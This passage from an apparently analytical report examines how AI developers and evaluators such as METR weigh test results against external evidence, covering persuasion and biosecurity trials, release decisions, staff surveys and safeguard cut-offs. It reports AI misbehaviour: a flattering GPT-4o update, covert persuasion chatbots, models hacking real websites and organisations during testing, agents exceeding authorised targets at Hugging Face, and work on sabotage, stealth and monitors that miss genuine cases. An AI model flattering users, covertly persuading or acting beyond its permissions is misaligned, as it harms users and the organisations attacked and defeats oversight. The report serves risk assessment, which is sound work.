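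But people in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

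Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's earlier opinions, the 95% interval would extend about 0.09 either side of each estimate. The covert effect could then be zero or as high as about 0.12, a third of the open estimate, while the open effect would clearly be above zero.

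This experiment is a better comparison than the ones in biology and software because it tested both kinds of persuasion in a single study and on the same issue, so the gap can't be due to different researchers or recruitment. The gap may shrink over time if people forget the open conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the effect of talking to an earlier model remained a month later. At that rate, 21 points would fall to about 8, still far more than 1.

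Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had already pointed out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance. Kalla worked on both papers, so they are not independent.

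Campaigns do seem to have struggled to get voters to engage with chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had been as persuadable as the participants who had an open conversation, opinion among all the targeted voters would have moved by 1.7% of 21 points, or about 0.36 points.

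Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and that polls nevertheless underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations, but it does make a very large effect from AI advertising harder to believe.

The covert experiment alone doesn't justify dismissing the danger either, because total influence depends on reach as well as on the effect per person. If half of all voters used one company's chatbot and it moved each of them by 1 point, opinion would shift by half a point overall, more than the text-message campaign would have achieved under the generous assumption above. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to show that this would happen. But whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't need users to agree to a debate. The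 experiment also tested only one policy over eight weeks, so a longer campaign or a subject people care less about might have a different result.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from who took part. Becker and colleagues studied people who already knew their code better than any model could, while Active Site studied people who often didn't know what to ask. AI may be most useful to those in between. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A group planning an attack would probably try to recruit someone like that, and could keep working for years instead of eight weeks.

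However, the laboratory trial also made some things easier than in real life. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine. So the trial's 5.2% figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real group could do. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

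Tests and trials also use different tasks. A benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, and a grader can mark it immediately. Work on a large software project depends on unwritten knowledge of how its parts fit together, and Becker and colleagues identified this as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. In the persuasion study, a covert chatbot could try to persuade its user only when the user happened to mention the policy, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy.

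If a model scores well on written biology tests but beginners using it still fail in the lab, an assessor can ask what might close that gap, such as a model that watches the work through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen. The release of such a product would be a reason to revise the risk estimate, even if the underlying model's test scores had not changed.

### What an old trial can rule out

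Trials with people give the most realistic evidence, but it is usually also the oldest, because the publication delay described earlier is especially long for them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and the middle half of trials ranged from 6 to 30 months. The median preprint, a paper released before formal review, tested a model only three months old. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, models gain about 25 points in 21 months.

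Results from all three fields show that a reassuring trial can quickly go out of date. Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, and AI seemed to hinder them in the first but help them in the second, about a year later, though the later estimate is uncertain. In biology, a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In Anthropic's later trial of two newer models, Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. These ratios come without confidence intervals, and the two trials may have set different tasks, so they are only suggestive.

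Researchers had previously concluded that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer that relied on the earlier research to conclude that its new model was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement would have been wrong, as would one that assumed all new models were equally persuasive.

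Whether a null result still applies to a newer model depends on why people failed, and Active Site's trial gives some of the reasons. Its participants got wrong DNA sequences from their models, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools made for biology make far fewer such errors. Better models would not necessarily have improved the participants' manual skills, so failures caused by a lack of those skills may persist with newer models.

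An alarming result usually still applies to a stronger model, unless the people or their circumstances have changed, for example if voters have learned to ignore chatbot messages.

Researchers can shorten the delay by letting participants switch to new models as companies release them. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. But the result then describes a mixture of mostly older models, and the final figure doesn't show how much each one helped.

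## How have developers weighed the evidence in real decisions?

Controlled trials with people take so long that developers usually have to decide whether to release a new model before anyone has run one on it. A few developers have later explained what evidence they relied on instead. For five cases from April 2025 to August 2026, enough information is public to compare what the tests indicated, what else people knew and how well the judgement held up.

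### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version had done well in automated tests, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' concerns.

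The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its published explanation, the company said the release was the wrong decision and accepted that the testers had noticed something that did not show up in its measurements. It promised to let testers' impressions block future releases even when the measured results look good.

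The testers' impressions came from using the model, so they were model-specific results, like the scores they contradicted. External evidence arrived only after the release, when users posted examples. Those examples resolved the question within days because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could act on them because it ran the model on its own computers.

The user trial was misleading about flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. If 90% of flattering versions and 70% of other versions would do well in such a trial, a good result would raise the probability of flattery from 10% to 12.5%. A developer can avoid mistaking such a result for reassurance by asking, before it sees a score, whether the fault it fears would lower that score.

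### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

A month later Anthropic had to decide how to guard against a harm that it could not undo by withdrawing a model. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its uplift trial, Claude Opus 4 had improved people's results more than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had. Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had done so. It applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution and released Sonnet 4 without them.

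OpenAI released GPT-4o because nobody had shown that anything was wrong. Anthropic required evidence that the danger was absent, so it added protections when it was uncertain.

Preparation also made the precaution easier to take, since a company with nothing ready would have had to delay the release or go ahead without safeguards. Anthropic had published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024. They included limits on who could use the model and how, automatic filters on requests and replies, later checks of conversations, and a fast response to new ways around the filters.

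Nobody can tell whether Opus 4 would have helped anyone make a weapon without the safeguards, but it later became clear that Anthropic had not applied them everywhere. The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review of all the company's models, listed the filters among its defences and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with the filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It then raised its February rating to "low", a correction that no test of a model's abilities could have prompted.

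By February 2026 Anthropic also had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the next biological threshold, which concerns more expert help. It asked specialists with doctorates to write a laboratory procedure for rebuilding a difficult virus, and counted how many of 18 possible critical errors they made.

| Model the specialists used | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
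| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

The groups with more time made fewer errors, so the trial can't show which model helped most. Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may explain some of the difference. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thinks better reflects what would stop someone in a real laboratory. The averages for all three models were above both thresholds, but the change widened Opus 4.5's margin from 1.1 errors to 3.8.

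Some of the written and computer-based tests were much less reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average, and became the first Anthropic model to pass the lower limit on all six computational biology tasks. Anthropic gave more weight to the trial and to more than a dozen experts who had probed the model. The experts found that it sped up research but was not consistently original and sometimes invented references. This was a reasonable choice, given how little of the models' written ability carried over to the laboratory in Active Site's trial. However, the decision depended on a trial with uneven time limits and on a threshold that Anthropic had recently moved.

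### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had even less evidence when it considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Its threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that ability. On another task, it made code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. The model used a new scaffold that more than doubled the speedup it achieved in the standard setup, so better tools might have revealed even more ability.

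Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It asked 16 of them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field after three months of work on its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their answers to this question, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. The company concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

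The follow-up was sensible, but the company asked only the people whose answers were alarming. If any of the other eleven had misread the question, the follow-up would have missed it, so the follow-up could change the result only by making it less alarming.

Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone" and thought that models in the near future could very well cross the threshold. It therefore published an analysis of sabotage risk, which its policy would have required only if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. In the risk report that followed, it rated the danger from automated research "very low".

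METR reviewed that rating with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects most strongly to the survey, whose lowest option, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people put the chance at zero or at 40%, which is far from "very low".

METR also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could say at most that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

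The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, its opening line described it as one of the main inputs to the decision, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was less worried about the wording and the number of respondents than about whether staff can judge such things at all, since developers in its earlier trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

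Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, AI might greatly speed up progress without fully automating research, for example by running every experiment and analysing every result while people chose the research questions. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology and cyberwarfare, without arguing why AI research would be automated first. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants evidence for it.

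Anthropic privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. This lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough. From the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating.

METR nevertheless accepted the rating, based on its own tests of the model, which include estimates of how long a software task it can complete, and on external evidence. People had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and there had been no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

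METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that either includes a lowest option such as "less than 1%" or lets people give any percentage. It also suggested tracking figures that might change before a threshold is crossed, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its research spending.

### How much does silence prove?

When METR sent Anthropic its drafts on 27 April, Opus 4.6 had been public for about eleven weeks. The lack of a credible report in that time is strong evidence against the ability only if a model with the ability would probably have prompted one.

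Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that the model can automate a field of research. If such an ability would lead to a public report within eleven weeks 80% of the time, seeing no report in that time lowers the estimate to about 2%. If it would lead to one only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 8%.

The higher figure is more plausible for full automation of a field. Many companies and laboratories were trying to use the model for research, and a success would have been hard to hide and profitable to announce. But a company that had automated its own research might keep quiet to protect its lead, and users need time to build good tools. Anthropic's threshold allowed three months for building them, slightly longer than the period without announced successes that METR could observe.

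A lack of reported incidents is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because successful sabotage leaves few signs. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (completed March 2026) that catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very unlikely. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But it also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

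Anthropic measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and reported a worrying improvement. It then told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

Anthropic's own experience soon showed that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months, even at a company that monitors its models. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites the company's account of incidents in which its models attacked real organisations during testing. The earliest took place in April 2026, the same month that METR cited the lack of reports about Opus 4.6, and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing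 its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The April incident doesn't undermine METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6, because it didn't involve public use or the ability METR was assessing.

The incidents were also rare. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and that three of those cases, about one in 47,000, involved hacking real websites. If every run had carried the same risk, a check of 3,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 94% chance of finding no hacking.

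Anthropic's routine monitoring might not have caught them either. A second automated check removes false alarms from the first, so that staff can read the roughly 50 most worrying cases each week. According to the same commentary, the second check reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. A lack of alerts from such a system is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if the discarded cases have something in common.

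Anthropic had no such silence to go on when it released Opus 4.6, and Model M's developer has none now.

So far, events have not contradicted METR's conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic still believed that its newer and much stronger models could not replace its research staff.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic was less confident by then. On 14 August it published the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable "Model 2". Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data.

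Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing, about automated research, that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic's confidence fell because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, to replace some of the saturated ones. CoBench measures how many problems a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic's staff had solved all of these problems, and the test leaves out those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, already solved reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. On a general index of abilities, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. An assessor who used only the index would have concluded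 that little had changed, but on CoBench Model 2 covered more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%.

By this time Anthropic's threshold depended partly on whether AI had doubled the speed of AI progress. Publicly, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR a less definite version. The company's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

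METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the likely error in estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. "Less than two" was therefore accurate as a central estimate but misleading about how close the figure was to the threshold of two.

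The wording mattered because Anthropic had planned several protections for when its models reached this threshold, and the company itself was deciding whether that had happened. The plans included ambitious security projects and complete records of its internal AI development, which it would search for signs of trouble.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning. The company most fears AI that improves itself so quickly that a year's progress equals at least a thousandfold increase in computing power, which is far beyond a doubling in speed.

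Outsiders can't easily check the company's or the evaluator's reasoning. Alongside the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question about which informed people might disagree.

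METR's access to Anthropic improved greatly in October, when, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, though it removed nothing. With better access, METR knew more, but the public could see less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

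The other main change in August concerned misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its operators' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Its structured argument, built from eight claims about its models' abilities, likely behaviour and safeguards, still supported "very low". The external evidence outweighed this internal argument, but raised the rating by only one step on a scale whose levels have no defined probabilities. In his commentary, Mowshowitz agreed that the risk was at least "low" and said he would have been inclined to call it "medium".

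### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of those incidents was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. Earlier assessments had considered this general kind of danger, including METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, four months before the break-in. Such assessments become outdated as companies replace their agents and give them new tasks and permissions.

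Anthropic's February risk report had also covered AI systems that escape or run without permission, among eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Like the August edition, it concentrated on models acting on dangerous goals. Mowshowitz objects that this focus leaves out much of what happened at OpenAI, where most of the harm, including accidental damage to the company's training process, was a by-product of agents pursuing something else. An assessor who looked only for hostile aims could have missed that danger.

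Existing tests had a similar gap. OpenAI did not build a test for whether a model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack until the break-in showed the need for one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test so often that a handful of trials would have revealed the problem. But the test is easy to design with hindsight, and it uses very difficult or impossible tasks that earlier testers had no particular reason to choose.

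Developers revised their judgements within weeks. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic searched its records, found three incidents of its own and raised its misalignment rating. The European Commission questioned both companies in October.

OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's new rating were based on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI acted on tests and expert assessments of what Astra could do. The incidents mainly showed what existing models would do when their containment failed. Astra's later score of 0% on the new test is evidence about how it would behave in that situation, and doesn't mean it is less able to hack.

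Anthropic's search also shows that an incident at one company can be useful evidence about another. OpenAI's disclosure did not involve any Anthropic model, but it prompted Anthropic to look for the same failure, which it found. The Casar letter argues that nothing in the company's account suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If Anthropic had ignored the disclosure, it would have kept its reassuring rating for longer.

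### Which evidence carried each decision

The table compares the evidence that had the most influence on each decision with what came later.

| Case | Evidence that carried the decision | Direction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A trial with users (model-specific) | Reassuring | Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it |
| Claude Opus 4 | An uplift trial that could not rule out the danger (model-specific) | Cautious | Anthropic later found a large gap in its safeguards |
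| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | A survey of staff who had used the model (model-specific) | Reassuring | METR rejected the argument but accepted the conclusion, using its own tests and the lack of public reports |
| August 2026 report, automated research | Estimates of how much AI had sped up progress (mostly external) | Reassuring, with less confidence | METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold |
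| August 2026 report, misalignment | The July incidents (external) | Cautious | Anthropic raised its rating by one level |
| GPT-6 Astra after the break-in | Tests and expert assessments of Astra (model-specific) | Cautious | OpenAI slowed the release |

Developers based all four decisions about releasing a particular model mainly on model-specific evidence, as one would expect before outsiders had used the models. But that evidence varied widely in kind. The survey on Opus 4.6 and the testers' unease about GPT-4o were both people's impressions of a model, yet Anthropic relied on the survey while OpenAI set the unease aside. Each company chose the interpretation that allowed it to go ahead, which turned out badly for GPT-4o and, as far as anyone can tell, well for Opus 4.6.

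External evidence mostly changed judgements that developers had already made. It usually made those judgements more cautious, but the months without reports about Opus 4.6 had the opposite effect. They influenced METR more than Anthropic, which made its rating too early to consider them.

Six judgements from two companies are too few to show which kind of evidence is more reliable. The sample is also skewed, because missed dangers can become public, as they did with GPT-4o and at Hugging Face, while unnecessary precautions almost never do. If Opus 4 could not have helped anyone make a weapon, its filters inconvenienced some legitimate users for nothing, but no incident will reveal that. A history of known cases will therefore include more cases where developers were wrongly reassured than cases where they were too cautious, even if they make both mistakes equally often.

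## When should external evidence override a reassuring test?

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, it gave recent incidents more weight than an internal argument that still supported the lower rating. A developer with a new model usually faces a narrower choice about what to do when the model has passed its test but some outside evidence points the other way.

External evidence overrides a test when it leads the developer or regulator to take a different action from the one the test alone would justify. Suppose Model M's pass alone would justify an ordinary release. Filtering users' requests, limiting who can use M or delaying it because of the two intrusions would each be an override, but going ahead with the ordinary release while feeling less sure would not. The decision therefore depends on the drawbacks of each action as well as on how likely the danger is.

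### The cut-off for acting

Suppose the choice is between releasing a model as it is and adding safeguards. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

cost of releasing as it is = *p* × cost of a miss

cost of adding safeguards = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The two are equal when *p* reaches a cut-off:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

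Adding safeguards is the better choice when the chance of danger is above the cut-off. If a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. By the earlier calculation, M still has an 8% chance of being dangerous after its pass, so it should get safeguards. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, releasing 100 models like M as they are would lead to an expected loss of 8 × 19, or 152 units, while adding safeguards to all of them would lead to a loss of 92. If the external evidence had supported a prior of 10% instead of 30%, M would have had a 2% chance of being dangerous after its pass. The expected losses would then be 38 and 98 units, and the developer should release M as it is.

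With this test and these costs, external evidence should override a pass whenever it puts the prior probability of danger above 20%. M's developer reached 30% only by counting the two reported intrusions. Without them the prior would have been about 18%, and a pass would have left a 4% chance of danger. The decision therefore depends on those two ambiguous reports, so the developer should investigate them first.

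Doctors have reasoned this way since Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* They may treat a patient for malaria even when the disease is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). Elkan derives the same rule for classification programs in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

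The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset in which refusing a bad customer costs a bank nothing and refusing a good one costs one unit, although the bank keeps the same money either way. Similarly, M's safeguards cost the same whether or not M is dangerous. If they cost 1 unit and prevent 20 units of harm, leaving a dangerous M without them is 19 units worse than applying them, and the cut-off probability for using them is 1 ÷ 20. If they prevented only 10 units, the cut-off would be 1 ÷ 10, and M's 8% chance of being dangerous would not justify them. A developer needs stronger evidence to impose a weak safeguard than an effective one that costs the same.

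A second mistake is to count the same thing in both the probability and the loss. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns doctors about this in cases such as recurrent blood clots, where the event that defines the disease is also the event that treatment should prevent. M has an 8% chance of having the dangerous ability and, in the earlier illustration, a 1.6% chance of causing actual harm. The 19-to-1 ratio already allows for the chance that nobody misuses a dangerous model. A developer that compared 1.6% with the 5% cut-off would count that chance twice and wrongly release M as it is. The matching cut-off for harm would be 1%.

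The ratio itself is a value judgement, and the answer depends on it.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Cut-off | M, at 8% | M with a 10% prior, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Release as it is | Release as it is |
| 9 | 10% | Release as it is | Release as it is |
| 19 | 5% | Add safeguards | Release as it is |
| 99 | 1% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

M's result changes at a ratio of about 11, and a board may find it easier to debate whether the ratio is above or below that than whether it is exactly 19. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much each patient minds a treatment's side effects compared with the disease. A patient bears both the side effects and the disease, but a developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm while strangers bear most of the harm from a miss. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the ratio,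 and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators are the most legitimate choice.

The probabilities are also too uncertain for a mechanical rule. M's plausible range, 2% to 21%, includes the 5% cut-off. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, and note that well-calibrated expert estimates are hard to get. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

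Other industries often set two risk limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could similarly hold a model back if its risk is above an upper limit and release it without extra safeguards if its risk is below a lower one.

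### Conditions that favour an override

Developers that don't trust their probability estimates can still judge whether to override a reassuring test by looking mainly at five conditions. Three make danger more probable: harm already seen with a similar model, a known flaw in the test, and agreement between independent sources. The other two, severe potential harm and a precaution with few downsides, lower the probability of danger needed to justify an override.

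If criminals got serious help from a rival model that scored about the same as M or lower, M can probably give the same help. If the rival scored much higher, M may lack whatever made it useful. Either way, the evidence counts only if the harm came from the model's help, which is still unclear for the two intrusions.

The case for overriding a reassuring test is stronger when the test has a known flaw that could explain why it missed an ability. Stopping a test while the model's score is still rising could hide an ability, but counting refusals as successes could not. A flaw can also lie in the reasoning that connects the score to the conclusion. In its published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Tests suggested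 that Gemini did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the safety case with two accidents that did not involve AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, so a model that is bad at stealth might also do great damage if it had access to the right system. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case alone refutes a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If the objection is right, even perfect test results would not support DeepMind's conclusion.

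External evidence is more likely to override a reassuring test when it comes from several independent sources. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and hears three alarming accounts, each twice as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. If the accounts are independent, they raise the probability to 47%, and a pass on M's test lowers it only to 16%. If all three repeat one original, they raise it to 18%, and a pass lowers it to 4%, so the developer can release the model as it is.

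**Severe or irreversible harm.** A developer that publishes M for download can't add safeguards later. If that makes missing a real danger 99 times worse than a false alarm, even a 2% chance of danger would be a reason to offer M only through the developer's own servers. But severity alone can't justify an override, because almost any capable model could contribute to some imaginable disaster.

Anthropic's advance preparation reduced the burden of its precaution with Claude Opus 4. If M's developer had nothing ready and had to hold M back, at four times the burden, the cut-off would rise to 20% and M's 8% would not justify the delay. The developer should count the burden on both itself and users, including the defenders who would lose a useful tool.

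| Condition | Does M's case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Harm with a comparable or weaker model | Partly. The rival scored about the same, but its contribution is unclear |
| A known flaw that explains a miss | Only if testers stopped M while its score was still rising |
| Several independent sources | Doubtful. The panel may be repeating the two intrusion reports |
| Severe or irreversible harm | More clearly if the developer publishes M for download |
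| A cheap precaution | Yes, if the safeguards are ready |

M's developer therefore has a reasonable case for releasing M with safeguards, but a poor one for cancelling it. The conditions would also have favoured postponing the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for flattery and a short delay would have done little harm, although the testers' unease was not external evidence.

### When the test should stand

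A dangerous ability found in an old model is still a reason for concern about newer ones, but bad behaviour often does not carry over, because developers can train it away. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets, but that alone is not enough reason to distrust GPT-6 Astra's clean result without some reason to think the test missed something. If a new model shows a dangerous ability in a well-run test, its developer should not be reassured because an old model lacked it.

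Expert opinions can also be out of date, overstating or understating the risk. The virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high, so they no longer give a developer a good reason to override a reassuring laboratory test of a similar model. If the same experts have seen the trial's results and are still worried, their reasons deserve attention.

Repeated press reports of one incident are also weak grounds for overriding a reassuring test, because together they count as only one piece of evidence. If the original source is anonymous and nobody has published technical evidence, the incident may justify a few days of investigation or a new test, but it hardly justifies a long delay.

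### Why a quiet record rarely cancels an alarming test

A clean record after release can be too weak to justify removing safeguards, though a company that wants to remove them may be tempted to rely on it. Suppose M had failed its test, which would have raised the probability of danger from 30% to 87%. The developer releases it with safeguards, and nobody reports an attack for some months. If a dangerous M had an 80% chance of causing a public report by then, the lack of reports lowers the probability of danger to 58%. With a 99% chance of a report, the probability of danger would still be about 6%, above the 5% cut-off. The chance of a report would have to exceed 99.2% before the developer could treat M as safe.

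Few serious misuses are nearly that visible. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various doubts about a cyberattack assessment were to be justified. The models put 69% on the doubt that "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". That is an estimate of whether the doubt is justified, not of the share of attacks that stay secret, so it shouldn't go into the formula. But Anthropic took about three months to notice that its own models had attacked a real organisation, and a victim with less access to the evidence could take longer.

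The safeguards may also be why nothing has happened. A developer that removed the filters because of M's clean record would be relying on evidence gathered while the filters were in place.

A lack of reported problems can outweigh an alarming test when the predicted failure is common and easy to notice. If a test suggests that a chatbot will give a particular bad answer once in every 1,000 conversations, a million conversations should produce about 1,000 cases. Even if users reported only 1% of them, the developer should expect ten reports, and the chance of receiving none would be less than 1 in 20,000. METR's use of the quiet months after Claude Opus 4.6's release was reasonable for a similar reason.

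### Precaution and its critics

Critics of precaution worry that restrictions accumulate because every incident is a reason to add a safeguard, but no event shows that a safeguard was unnecessary. Britain introduced the rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable in its 1974 workplace safety law. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that critics call this rule vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation.

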